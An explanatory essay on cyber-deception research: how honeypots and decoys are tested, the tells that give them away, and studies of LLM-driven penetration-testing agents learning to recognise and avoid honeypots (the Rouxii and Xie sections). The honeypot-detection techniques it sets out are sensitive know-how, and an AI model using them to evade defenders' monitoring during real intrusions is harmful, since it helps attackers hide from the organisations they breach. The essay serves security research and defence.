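# How attackers and defenders adapt to each other in security evaluations: recognising decoys, mistaking real systems for decoys, and keeping tests realistic

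## What decoys are and how their effect is tested

In computer security, a decoy is a fake asset, such as a machine, network service, file, password or web link, that a defender plants in the hope that an attacker will touch it. Nobody needs the decoy for their work, so anyone who uses it does so either by mistake or with bad intent, and the defender learns of an intruder whom the firewall missed. A decoy can also waste the intruder's time, and some decoys let the defender watch how the intruder works. Researchers call the wider practice cyber deception, which in *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (Lu, Wang and Zhao, 2020) includes hiding true information as well as displaying false information.

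A decoy's effect depends mostly on what the attacker believes. Attackers study decoys and learn to recognise them, defenders change the decoys, and eventually each side acts on what it expects the other to do. This makes decoys hard to test, because the result depends on what the attacker already knows.

### Honeypots, honeytokens and tells

A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that the defender watches. A honeytoken is decoy data, such as a false password in a settings file that raises an alert when somebody tries to log in with it. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) points out that defenders can put honeytokens on the business's real machines as well as on honeypots.

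Sources define "decoy" and "honeypot" differently. NIST, the US standards institute, has a glossary entry for "honeypot" that covers both a single file on a server and a whole system. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) uses "decoy" only for cheap fake machines and contrasts them with elaborate honeypots. Suppliers also use terms inconsistently. This was among the findings of a pilot that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ran with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The broad sense of "decoy", which includes honeypots and honeytokens, is convenient for discussing recognition because all of them can have features that give them away.

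A tell is an observable feature that gives a decoy away. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, a honeypot that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollure has no language model behind it, so it would have answered some requests faster than Ollama does, and that speed would have been a tell. The researchers timed ten real calls for each kind of request and added matching delays to Ollure. When a visitor asks for a model that is supposedly not yet in memory, Ollure waits an extra 52 to 54 seconds.

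### Low and high interaction

Honeypots differ in how much they let a visitor do. A low-interaction honeypot may be just a small program that answers a scan as if the machine were running a login service, with nothing to break into. A high-interaction honeypot is a full machine with a working operating system that an attacker can break into, explore and control while the defender records every command. *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (Reti, Elzer and colleagues, 2023) places a medium level between them, where the visitor can use the services but cannot reach the operating system.

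Ollure has a low and a medium version. The low version returns the same fixed reply to every prompt, and its list of models doesn't change when a visitor asks it to download one. The medium version remembers each visitor while they stay active, updates the list and can do simple sums.

Decoys that allow more interaction generally reveal more about the attacker but take more work to run. Ferguson-Walter notes that a high-interaction honeypot has to be safe, interesting and up to date as well as realistic, and that many organisations have neither the staff for this nor any wish to study attackers. Cheap decoys have lower fidelity, meaning they match the real thing less closely in the respects that matter, but they may still be enough to raise an alarm.

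### On the open Internet

The simplest test is to put a honeypot on the Internet and record who connects to it. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) uses the number of connections, successful logins and failed logins, and the length of each session. Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of Ollure for 84 days in the summer of 2026. They put a low and a medium version on a commercial cloud and another pair on a university network, and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

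Interaction totals can misrepresent how well a decoy works, because a single script stuck in a loop can inflate them. The low versions of Ollure, which were cruder, drew about 203,000 interactions, compared with about 88,000 for the medium versions. But one address sent 63,690 requests to a low version, and the number of addresses that visited each kind was almost the same (1,799 for low and 1,859 for medium). Addresses returned slightly more often to the medium version.

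Not every visitor to a honeypot is an attacker. Companies such as Shodan and Censys scan the whole Internet to catalogue it, and their scans reach honeypots too. *InferD* (2026), which describes another honeypot for AI servers, reports that known scanning services made up a substantial share of the sources that contacted the honeypot over eight weeks, and that many sources sent a single request and never returned. The paper draws no conclusions about attackers in general from one server, which seems right. A visitor who leaves after one request may be a scanner that has finished its work or an attacker who has recognised the decoy, and the log looks the same in both cases.

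Tests on the Internet attract real attackers, whose motives are not quite the same as those of hired testers. Some of Ollure's visitors tried to read password files, and some tried to install software for mining cryptocurrency.

### With hired attackers

A controlled exercise gives up some of this realism, but the researchers know who the attackers are and what they have heard. The participants are usually red teamers, professionals whom organisations pay to attack their own networks. Ferguson-Walter describes a case study of a three-person red team on a working research network. In the opening round, the team did not know that decoys were present. Decoys made up 19% of the machines on that part of the network, but the team aimed 83% of its exploits (attempts to break in through a known flaw) at them. It chose the machines that looked weakest, and many of those were decoys. When the exploits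 failed, the team tended to blame its typing or its tools.

A test of three people with no comparison group cannot settle much, so a larger experiment followed. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues had more than 130 red teamers attack a test network over two days. The researchers independently varied whether decoys were present and whether they told participants beforehand that there might be deception, which gave four groups. Comparing these groups separates the effect of the decoys from the effect of the warning.

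The network held 50 real machines, and the groups with decoys also faced 50 fake ones. The researchers had considered replacing 25 real machines with decoys, which would have kept the total constant. They added decoys instead because defenders do so in practice, and they accepted that part of any delay would come from the larger number of machines to attack.

With decoys present, 52% of commands went to decoys, but half the machines were decoys, so choosing targets at random would have given about 50%. This figure therefore shows only that the decoys diluted the attacks, whereas the decoys in the case study attracted far more attacks than their share of the network would predict. Other measures are more informative. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine, and successes with the most popular exploit fell by 65%. Ferguson-Walter, Major and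 colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, found that decoys held back attackers' progress by a statistically significant margin.

An exercise can also give every participant the same task and measure how many complete it. *The Moonraker Study* (2020) asked participants to steal particular data from a virtual network where some machines had deceptive features. Significantly fewer participants succeeded when deception was present. Ferguson-Walter reports that they spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

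Above all, the experimenter can ask participants what they thought they were looking at. In Tularosa, few participants correctly identified a decoy. However, participants worked for only two days, and more than half said their usual engagements last a week or longer. There were also no live defenders, so attackers risked nothing by making noise. All the participants were American professionals doing a legal job, and it is an open question whether criminals behave the same way. Exercises are also expensive. *Honeyquest* (2024) uses a cheaper method to measure how enticing a decoy is, replacing the network with a questionnaire.

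### In simulation

A simulation replaces the human attacker with a program, which an experimenter can run thousands of times. Reti and colleagues wrote three attacker programs that follow fixed rules. Their "standard" attacker finds out which addresses are in use, picks a machine at random, scans it, tries to break in, and moves on to another. It wins by taking over the machines marked as sensitive, and loses if it breaks into a honeypot or runs out of steps. In a network of ten ordinary machines, adding two honeypots cut its chance of winning from 77% to 34%.

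Much of that drop follows from the simulation's rules. None of the three programs has a step for judging whether a machine is real, so they cannot recognise honeypots. An attacker that takes machines in random order from a network with three sensitive machines and two honeypots would reach a sensitive machine before a honeypot 60% of the time, and all three before either honeypot 10% of the time. In the simulation, the rates were 55% and 5%. The simulation can help defenders work out how many decoys to buy if attackers cannot recognise them, but it doesn't test whether they can. Reti and colleagues say that their figures hold only for the settings they chose.

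A test can use a more realistic network and still automate the attacker. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) runs real attack tools against emulated networks, which consist of working virtual machines rather than entries in a table. It measures how much data the attacker steals, how many machines it infects and how long it takes. When a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), chose the commands, 88% to 92% of them went to decoys. Because using a model costs money, that share is also a rough measure of money wasted. But the experimenter still has to specify the attacker beforehand, and Singer and colleagues acknowledge that Perry cannot test a defence against an attacker nobody has foreseen.

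| Test | Alerts raised | Attacker's progress | Time and money wasted | Decoys recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Internet | Yes, mixed with harmless scanning | Only inside the honeypot | Requests sent, length of session | No |
| Hired attackers | Yes | Yes, on real machines too | Minutes and commands spent on decoys | Yes, if somebody asks them |
| Simulation | Yes | Yes | Steps, minutes or commands | Only as the rules allow |

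### Counting right and wrong judgements

Recognition has two sides, because an attacker who is looking for decoys can also be wrong about real machines. Each machine either is a decoy or is real, and the attacker calls it one or the other, which makes four possible outcomes. Take a small network of 10 decoys and 90 real machines, and an attacker who is good at this but not perfect:

| | Attacker calls it a decoy | Attacker calls it real | Total |
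|---|---|---|---|
| It is a decoy | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| It is real | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of decoys that the attacker correctly calls decoys, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. A false flag is a real machine that the attacker wrongly calls a decoy, and the false flag rate is the share of real machines that meet this fate: 9 out of 90, or 10%. (Elsewhere in security "false flag" means an attack made under somebody else's name.)

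Neither rate means much alone. An attacker who calls every machine a decoy has a perfect hit rate but has ruled out every real target. Because real machines are much more common than decoys, even a low false flag rate can produce many mistakes. In the example, 9 of the 17 machines the attacker suspects are real. The same imbalance also favours the defender in another way. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) argues that attackers tend to assume a machine is real, even against the evidence, because most machines are.

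The hit rate matters to the defender because it affects the chance of an alarm. An attacker who cannot recognise decoys and breaks into ten of the hundred machines at random has about a 67% chance of touching at least one decoy. An attacker who picks the ten at random from the 83 machines that look real in the table has about a 23% chance.

Few published results contain enough information to fill in such a table. On the Internet, the defender owns only decoys, so there is no row for real machines, and in a simulation, the programmer builds in any recognition. Tularosa collected people's answers, but Ferguson-Walter's summary figure for misidentified machines combines decoys taken for real, real machines taken for decoys, and mistakes about the operating system. The table also allows only a yes or a no, whereas Lu and colleagues distinguish between deceptions that the attacker believes, suspects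 or disbelieves. An attacker who is merely suspicious may or may not go ahead.

### When the attacker has read the manual

Suppose a company builds ten decoys and hires a team that has never heard of the product. The team recognises none of them. In the network above, such an attacker has a 67% chance of setting off an alarm, and the company publishes this result together with a manual. A year later, another attacker reads the manual, finds a detail that gives the decoys away, and recognises eight of the ten. The chance of an alarm is now 23%. The decoys have not changed and the original test was sound, but its result applied only to attackers who had not read the manual.

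Other kinds of knowledge can also make decoys less effective. Singer and colleagues ran the same set of decoys against two automated attackers in a copy of the network from the 2017 Equifax breach. The decoys delayed one attacker by 49%, but delayed the other, which already had the layout of the network, by only 2.5%. That second attacker touched decoys only after it had stolen everything it was targeting.

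When a defender plants a decoy, attackers learn to recognise it. The defender then disguises the decoy, or makes real machines look like decoys, and attackers learn to expect the disguise. The two sides may or may not eventually stop adapting to each other.

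## How attackers recognise decoys

Attackers infer whether a machine is a decoy from what they can observe, such as a reply, a delay or a folder of files. A feature, however odd, is evidence of a decoy only if decoys show it more often than real machines do. If 80% of decoys and 10% of real machines send a certain reply, seeing that reply multiplies the odds that the machine is a decoy by eight.

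The conclusion also depends on how common decoys are. Most machines on a company network are real, and so were just over half of those the attacker suspected in the earlier example. On the open Internet, decoys can far outnumber real systems. *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, by the security vendor VulnCheck, reports more than 235,000 honeypots imitating Confluence, a program that companies use to share documents, and at most 4,000 real Confluence servers. If VulnCheck's own count is roughly right, about 98% of the servers that look like Confluence are honeypots, so an attacker needs evidence that a server is real.

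### Signatures and anomalies

A signature is a tell already traced to a particular decoy product, such as a default greeting that every copy sends. Several signatures together make up the product's fingerprint. An anomaly is anything that a real system of the claimed kind should not do. An attacker needs to know about the decoy to use a signature, and about the real system to spot an anomaly.

A script can check signatures quickly. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on honeypots and language models, singles out default settings as an especially easy way to recognise a honeypot, because thousands of owners never change them. But a signature stops working when the defender changes the detail it relies on. The review cites experiments with Cowrie, a popular open-source honeypot that imitates a machine with remote login, in which changing its greetings, files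 and services made it significantly harder to detect.

An anomaly can expose a decoy that nobody has written about. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) recorded language models reasoning from such anomalies without a list of tells. One model cited a login service that had accepted a username that should not exist, and another cited a supposed fuel-tank monitor that gave the same reply to every request.

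But real systems are often odd too. In the same experiments, a model found that a standard command was missing some of its usual options, and wrote that this happens both on honeypots and on ordinary machines that somebody has stripped down. It correctly called the machine a honeypot, but the same observation could have led it to mistake a real machine for one.

An attacker can also combine many weak signs. Bridges and colleagues describe a study that trained machine-learning programs to recognise honeypots from the services a machine offers, how its traffic flows and how fast it responds. The programs were highly accurate. However, the researchers got their examples of honeypots partly from websites that identify honeypots, so the programs may have learned to find the kind people could already find.

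### Before and after access

Anyone who connects to a service can see some evidence of whether it is a decoy, such as its greeting and how it handles an unusual request. Other evidence appears only after the attacker has got in and can run commands and look at files.

If an attacker recognises a honeypot before breaking in, they can leave, and the log shows only a short visit that might have been a harmless scan. If they recognise it after breaking in, the alarm has already gone off, which is enough for a defender who only wanted an alarm. A defender who wanted to study the attacker still misses most of the behaviour they hoped to observe. Vetterl and Clayton (2018) argue in *Bitter Harvest* that if attackers can recognise a honeypot from the opening exchange, any effort spent imitating the system behind it is wasted.

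An incomplete protocol is a common sign of a decoy. A protocol is the set of rules two programs follow to exchange messages, and most honeypots implement only the parts that visitors are likely to use. Honeypots also limit what a visitor can do after logging in. In January 2018, the honeypot Cowrie imitated 34 commands, some of them only partly, because its developers add commands when they see attackers using them. This saves work, but an attacker who tries something new will find that the imitation is incomplete.

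Attackers can also recognise a simple honeypot by its replies, because it may send back the same stored text every time, while a real machine's answers change with the question and over time. Each copy of the product contains the same text, so an attacker who has identified one copy can recognise the others.

Attackers can recognise a decoy when it responds too slowly or too quickly. Delays in Honeyd, an early program that simulated whole networks of honeypots, could differ from those of real networks by a factor of ten. Ollure's makers slowed it down because it would otherwise have answered too quickly. Bridges and colleagues cite a test of ten language models used to write honeypot replies, in which the replies were sometimes unrealistically slow and sometimes unusually fast.

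Attackers can also recognise a decoy by its lack of use. People who work on a machine install programs, create accounts and leave half-finished files, but a honeypot may have only the files and accounts it came with. Its hardware can also look wrong. It may have too little memory for the kind of server it is supposed to be, or appear to run several large databases on one small household device.

Limits on outgoing traffic are the hardest evidence to remove. Defenders don't want an intruder to use their honeypot to attack other people, so they restrict what it can send, which makes it somewhat less realistic. Attackers have exploited this for more than twenty years. In 2004, a researcher studying email spammers described a tool they used to check the machines that hid their addresses. If a machine reported making a connection for them but no connection arrived, the spammers concluded that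 it was a honeypot.

Language models can help with some of these problems by filling a decoy with varied, plausible files and responding sensibly to commands that nobody anticipated. In one of the studies in the review, 18 people tried two versions of a honeypot, and nearly 80% found the version with a language model more realistic than the fixed one. In another, five computer science students judged only 52% of a model's replies convincing. That study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a newer model would probably do better. It would not solve the problem of outgoing traffic, though, because a model can write a message saying that a download has succeeded, but no data will have moved.

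### The 2018 Internet scan

Attackers used to look for honeypots mainly by logging in and trying commands, so developers improved the commands. Vetterl and Clayton examined the protocol code underneath those commands. According to *We know where you live* (Vetterl, 2019), developers usually build a honeypot by taking an existing library that implements the protocol, writing a program on top that behaves like the real system, and then correcting the names and error messages. But the library's programmers never meant it to be indistinguishable from the standard server software. Both follow the same published rules, but those rules leave some details open, and the two sets of programmers handle them differently.

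To find these differences, Vetterl and Clayton sent many slightly varied opening messages to real server programs and honeypots in their laboratory. For SSH, the usual protocol for remote login, they sent about 11.3 million messages to each of 14 pieces of software. They turned each reply into a list of features and scored how similar the replies were from 0 to 1. On average, the SSH honeypots scored between 0.66 and 0.81 against the real software, and none matched it on every message. The researchers then picked the message that produced the least similar replies.

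They did the same for Telnet, an older remote-login protocol, and for web servers. Then they scanned 78% of all addresses in IPv4, the older but still widely used internet address system, and sent the chosen messages to the servers that responded, which didn't require logging in. They found 7,605 honeypots running nine programs: 2,779 for SSH, 1,166 for Telnet and 3,660 for the web. When they set the method to miss honeypots at the same rate as it wrongly flagged real servers, both error rates were about 1.8%.

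Vetterl and Clayton called this a "class break", meaning that it affects a whole type of honeypot and that small patches cannot fix it. They found thousands of differences between the library and the real software. If a developer corrects one, an attacker can use another as long as the honeypot is built on the same library.

### Publishing a tell and patching it

Usually, somebody finds a tell in a honeypot and reports or publishes it, and the honeypot's developers then release a new version without it. Copies already running remain recognisable until their owners update them, so attackers can keep using the old tell for as long as enough of those copies remain.

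Many outdated honeypots stay in use. Of the SSH honeypots found in the 2018 scan, 27% had not been updated in the previous 31 months, and only 39% included improvements made seven months earlier. The 758 honeypots in the first group were all copies of Kippo, whose author stopped developing it in 2015 and now directs users to Cowrie. Of these, 546 could still be recognised by a method that had been public for 44 months.

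*Counting Outdated Honeypots* (Vetterl, Clayton and Walden, 2019) gives the details, including some that the original paper left out. They come from four scans between March 2017 and January 2018. The researchers had logged in to the honeypots to check the versions more exactly, and a major conference had rejected an earlier draft on the grounds that this was illegal. Vetterl, Clayton and Walden argue at length that it was not, since anybody who puts a honeypot on the Internet wants strangers to log in.

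The researchers told Cowrie's developer about a difference in how the honeypot filled out its messages to the required length, which could give it away, and he corrected it in June 2017. Scans found the correction in 710 of the 1,938 copies of Cowrie on the Internet (37%) by September, and in 1,071 of 2,021 (53%) by January 2018. Nearly half the copies therefore still had the difference seven months after it was corrected, even though Cowrie was well maintained and the owners were mostly security professionals.

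The number of decoys running the oldest versions of Kippo fell from 1,384 to 546 over the four scans. The scans cannot show whether the owners of the missing decoys replaced them with something better or turned them off.

Later scans looked for other signs and found more honeypots. Bridges and colleagues report that one team wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and found more than 19,000. According to the same review, Srinivasa (2023) combined several kinds of test in stages and found more than 21,000. Some honeypots imitate industrial equipment. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2025 census of about 150,000 industrial control systems exposed to the Internet, which estimated that around one in five was a honeypot or otherwise suspicious.

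Each scan looked for different products and used different signs to identify them, so these figures don't show that the number of honeypots is growing. They also count only honeypots that somebody knows how to recognise. Srinivasa's methods, for example, cover only low- and medium-interaction honeypots. The total would miss a high-interaction honeypot that runs real software, or a simple one whose owner has disguised it well.

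### Language models with and without the tells

Cordeiro and colleagues built Rouxii, a program that tests how much the published signs of a honeypot help an AI agent recognise one. A language model chooses from a fixed set of scanning tools, reads the results, and decides whether each service is a honeypot, real or absent. The researchers used three openly available models of moderate size, DeepSeek-R1 32B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

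The targets were a real SSH service and three honeypot programs. Cowrie imitated SSH, Conpot imitated an industrial controller with a web page, and GasPot imitated a fuel tank monitor. The researchers arranged these targets in eleven network layouts and ran everything twelve times.

The experiment compared two groups of runs that used the same models, tools and networks and differed only in the prompt. In the uninformed group, the model received the tools' raw output. In the informed group, the prompt also pointed out known signs of a decoy in that output and gave rules for interpreting them.

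The experiment produced 1,544 reports, of which 792 came from the two Rouxii groups. The rest came from two other attack programs that the researchers ran for comparison. Each Rouxii group had 1,008 chances to recognise a honeypot service. The uninformed models did so 19% of the time, compared with 97% for the informed models. In all twelve rounds, the uninformed group stayed at or below 24% and the informed group at or above 94%.

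| Service | Uninformed models | Informed models |
|---|---|---|
| SSH honeypot, recognised | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Industrial honeypot's web page, recognised | 82 of 216 (38%) | 215 of 216 (almost 100%) |
| Industrial protocols, recognised | 9 of 648 (1%) | 623 of 648 (96%) |
| Real SSH service, wrongly called a honeypot | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (1%) |

The overall figure of 19% depends heavily on the mix of services. If the test had used only SSH, the improvement would have been from 68% to 98%, which is still large but much smaller. The uninformed models did reasonably well on SSH, which is common in their training data, and almost always failed on industrial protocols, which few people write about. This is consistent with them looking for anomalies, since they can only notice abnormal behaviour if they know what is normal.

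Cordeiro and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion: "Framing, not evidence, is the binding constraint on detection." They argue that the tools picked up tells in nearly every run of both groups. On the industrial honeypots, for instance, the tells were present in 853 of 857 uninformed cases, but the models recognised only 91 of those honeypots, nearly all of them from the web page.

Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call the problem "a knowledge gap", which seems more accurate than "framing". Framing usually means presenting the same information in a different way, but the informed models had extra information, a list of the features that identify particular honeypots. The researchers are right that evidence was not the limit, just as somebody can see a rash without knowing that it is a symptom of measles. A list of symptoms would supply the missing knowledge.

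The researchers could have settled the matter with a third group of models, told that honeypots might be present and asked to look carefully, but given no tells. A score close to 97% would have made framing a good explanation, while a score near 19% would have meant that the models must have needed the tells. The researchers did warn the models about honeypots in one question at the end of each run, but that question asked what the model would do next, after it had already made its judgements.

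The informed group's task was also unusually easy. Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot ran unmodified, and the prompt contained rules for exactly these three programs, plus a rule that would classify the real SSH service as real. A short conventional program could have applied the same rules, and the researchers used one to check the models' answers. The result shows that these models can reliably follow a list of signatures, except for DeepSeek-R1 on one industrial protocol, which accounted for 22 of the 29 mistakes. It cannot show how the models would handle decoys that are not on the list.

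The low rate of false flags also rests on limited evidence, because SSH was the only service with a real version. Every industrial service was fake, so a model that called them all honeypots without examining them would have scored perfectly on that part of the test, which supplied 864 of the 1,008 chances. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real industrial devices and make no claim about false flags for industrial services.

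The two other attack programs, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, were given no signs of a honeypot to look for, and did badly. HackingBuddy, which works only on SSH, recognised 31 of 198 honeypots (16%) and wrongly flagged 35 of 182 real services (19%) as honeypots. Because it flagged real services at a slightly higher rate than honeypots, its flags were no use for telling the two apart.

PentestGPT recognised 106 of the 1,008 honeypots (11%), but it got stuck on most of them and reached a genuine judgement on only 382. It recognised 28% of those. An agent that gets stuck has lost time to the honeypot, but that doesn't show that the disguise fooled it. The researchers present both programs as evidence that the effect is not peculiar to Rouxii. The results show that other uninformed agents struggle too, but not that the tells would help them. Testing that would require giving those agents the tells.

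### What recognition is worth on a fixed budget

Recognising a decoy is useful to an attacker only if it leads to better results elsewhere. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving an AI agent a limited budget for its language model, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025. The agent faced 8 honeypots and 12 real machines that their makers had left vulnerable for practice.

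Before trying to break in, the agent could run a screening test based on Vetterl and Clayton's approach. The test sends a machine unusual messages, compares its replies with those of known honeypots and real servers, and rejects the machine only if the replies to two separate messages both point to a honeypot. It detected 4 of the 8 honeypots and rejected none of the real machines. A simpler test based only on the server's greeting detected 3 honeypots and wrongly rejected one real machine. Xie and colleagues used different machines for the comparison set and the test, but say that some may belong to the same family, so familiar signatures may have helped the screening.

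After breaking in, the agent could run a second check. It first tested whether commands behaved as they would on a working operating system. If they did, the agent tried to send data from the machine to a collection point on the researchers' network. The check correctly identified all 8 honeypots and all 8 real machines the researchers tried it on.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had allowed this outgoing traffic on the real machines and blocked it on the honeypots. Data therefore arrived from every real machine and from no honeypot, so the check was in effect detecting a difference that the researchers had set up themselves.

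On other networks, organisations often prevent important servers from opening outside connections, and the check would misclassify those servers as honeypots. If four of the eight real machines had been locked down like this, the check's accuracy would have fallen from 100% to 75%. A high-interaction honeypot whose owner lets some traffic out could also pass as real. Xie and colleagues state that the result applies to their own containment settings.

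Under those settings, the check also cut the agent's average spending on a honeypot it had entered from 50 cents, with no rule for stopping, to about 4 cents. Xie and colleagues suggest judging honeypots partly by how much an attacker spends before reaching a confident decision, because even a honeypot that every attacker eventually recognises may be expensive to rule out.

The main experiment compared three ways of spending the budget. One agent chose machines at random. Another divided the money equally among the machines. The third used both checks and ranked the machines by how real they looked, how serious their known flaws were, and how much it had already spent on them. The table gives the average number of real machines that each agent broke into and confirmed as real. The maximum was four, because the agents couldn't break into the other real machines.

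| Budget | Random choice | Equal shares | Both checks and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

With $1 to spend, the agent could hardly break into anything, so choosing well made no difference. With $5, the agent that used the checks did best. But each figure is the average of only three runs, and the $5 averages come from totals of 7, 9 and 11 machines, so a couple of chance successes could account for much of the difference.

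Avoiding honeypots may also explain little of the advantage. At $5, the agent with the checks lost 18 cents to honeypots, compared with 20 cents for random choice and 23 cents for equal shares. The 2 to 5 cents saved would not pay for another real machine, since the first one cost this agent about 91 cents.

Xie and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, again with a budget of $5. Without the screening before access, the agent lost 61 cents to honeypots but still confirmed 3.33 real machines on average. Without the check after access, it confirmed 2.66, although the traffic settings had made this check infallible. Removing the rule that lowers a machine's rank as the agent spends money on it caused the biggest drop, to an average of 0.33. The agent never entered a honeypot in that case because it had spent its whole budget on the first few machines it tried.

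## How expecting decoys changes what attackers do

Xie and colleagues' agent checked for honeypots because they had programmed it to. Other attackers have to think of the possibility themselves. Even if they suspect that there are decoys, they may not recognise a particular one, and if they do recognise it, they may still not avoid it.

In the Tularosa study, a large experiment with professional red teamers, many participants were suspicious but almost none recognised a decoy. Thirty of them were warned that there might be deception and then faced 50 decoys. This group was more convinced than any other that deception was present, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report that only one participant correctly identified any decoy.

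In an earlier pilot, a red team correctly identified some machines as decoys but kept going back to them during the day to make sure, although its job was to steal data from real machines.

An attacker can also avoid decoys without recognising or even suspecting them. In the copy of the Equifax network, the automated attacker that already had the layout went straight to its targets and touched no decoys until it had finished stealing.

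Decoy alerts record only contact, and somebody who touches a decoy may have been fooled, curious or careless.

### The four Tularosa groups

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues analysed data from 123 of the 139 red teamers who took part. They excluded one session because of faulty data collection, another because it started late, and one person who didn't meet the entry requirements. Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical copy of the network. A second day followed under changed conditions, but the results here come from the first.

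Ferguson-Walter and colleagues instructed participants to play a skilled group that already had a foothold in a company's network and wanted to learn as much as possible without endangering later operations. The researchers did not plant a prize file because they feared it would give participants the wrong motive and might itself arouse suspicion. Participants decided for themselves what was worth reporting.

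The 25 Windows and 25 Linux decoys responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to break into one failed. Some closely imitated the real machines, and others appeared to have extra flaws. A failed exploit is weak evidence of a decoy, because exploits also fail on real machines when the attacker mistypes a setting or a scanner reports a flaw that isn't there.

The warning was a single sentence: "There may be deception on the network." Conference slides by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues label it as an addition for "Informed participants". The 2021 paper says instead that the groups with decoys received it, which is almost certainly a slip. That would rule out two of the four groups, the one that faced decoys without a warning and the one that was warned but had no decoys, yet both appear in that paper's design table and in the original 2019 paper.

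The researchers set out to test four hypotheses:

- Decoys and warnings hold attackers back.
- Decoys work even on attackers who know that the defender uses them.
- Believing in decoys holds attackers back even when there are none.
- Deception affects how attackers think and feel.

To measure progress, the researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic and screens, and had participants report their findings by chat to imaginary teammates. Many of the measures concern EternalBlue, a well-known exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The researchers had left this flaw unpatched on several real machines, and several decoys appeared to have it too.

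### What the decoys did

Participants who faced decoys loaded EternalBlue into their attack program an average of 4.6 times, compared with 17.3 times for those who did not. Those who faced decoys also aimed commands at fewer real machines (23 instead of 32), sent real machines about 25% less data, and made 17% fewer keystrokes.

The table shows the four groups separately. The first two rows of results are averages per participant, and the next two are group totals.

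| | No decoys, not warned | No decoys, warned | Decoys, not warned | Decoys, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue success messages on screen | 235 | 95 | 93 | 107 |
| EternalBlue failure messages on screen | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |
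| Participants who stole valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Altogether, 13 of the 63 participants without decoys stole valuable files, compared with 6 of the 60 with decoys. The difference in the number of files stolen had a p-value of 0.055, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 5.5% of the time if the decoys had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

Participants who faced decoys without a warning had no reason to doubt the machines and often retried failed exploits, which explains their 3,015 failure messages. In their end-of-day reports, equal numbers described the network as secure and as insecure. A company that hires a red team without mentioning its decoys could therefore receive a flattering report, because the team spent much of its time on machines that nobody could have broken into.

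Some participants grew more cautious when they met decoys and others less cautious, perhaps out of frustration. The amount of data participants sent varied most in the group that faced decoys without a warning, where the variance was four times that of the group with neither decoys nor a warning. The paper gives averages and p-values but no standardised effect sizes, which would show how large each difference is relative to this spread.

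Some of the paper's numbers are wrong. It gives 1.4 as the average number of successful exploits for everyone who faced decoys, which is impossible if the two groups averaged 2.3 and 1.9. For the use of a stolen administrator account, it reports a chi-square statistic of 4.48 with a p-value of 0.0034, but the correct p-value is about 0.034, so the decimal point was probably misplaced. The result is still significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

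The researchers also compared every relevant pair of groups but, for lack of space, reported only the significant differences. The number of comparisons matters because about one in twenty would look significant by chance even if there were no real effect. The evidence that decoys slowed attackers is still fairly strong, because many measures show the same pattern and the Moonraker experiment, with different software and participants, also found that deception hindered people.

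### What the warning added

The decoys affected participants' belief that deception was present more than the warning did. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues rated participants' answers from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception). The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without, and 3.21 with the warning and 2.58 without it. Only the effect of the decoys was statistically significant, and the analysis covered just 65 people. The unwarned groups also averaged above 1, so some people must have considered deception without being warned.

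Among participants who faced decoys, the warning changed how they approached them. All the differences in this table are statistically significant.

| Contact with decoys | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first decoy alert | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Decoys chosen as targets in the attack program, per participant | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Alerts for sending anything to a decoy, per participant | 12,677 | 17,903 |
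| Alerts for probing a single decoy repeatedly, per participant | 892 | 711 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Participants who were warned about decoys reached them sooner and touched them more often, but were half as likely to try logging in to one. They seem to have gone looking for the deception. The participant who identified some decoys also complained of wasting a lot of time looking for them.

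Ferguson-Walter and colleagues count both the increase in light contact and the drop in login attempts as benefits of the warning, because more light contact sets off more alarms and fewer login attempts mean less progress for the attacker. But a login attempt on a decoy gains the attacker nothing, so the drop could equally mean that warned participants were avoiding machines they distrusted. The researchers reply that these participants kept setting off decoy alerts all day. The warned participants also chose more decoys as targets, which counts against avoidance too.

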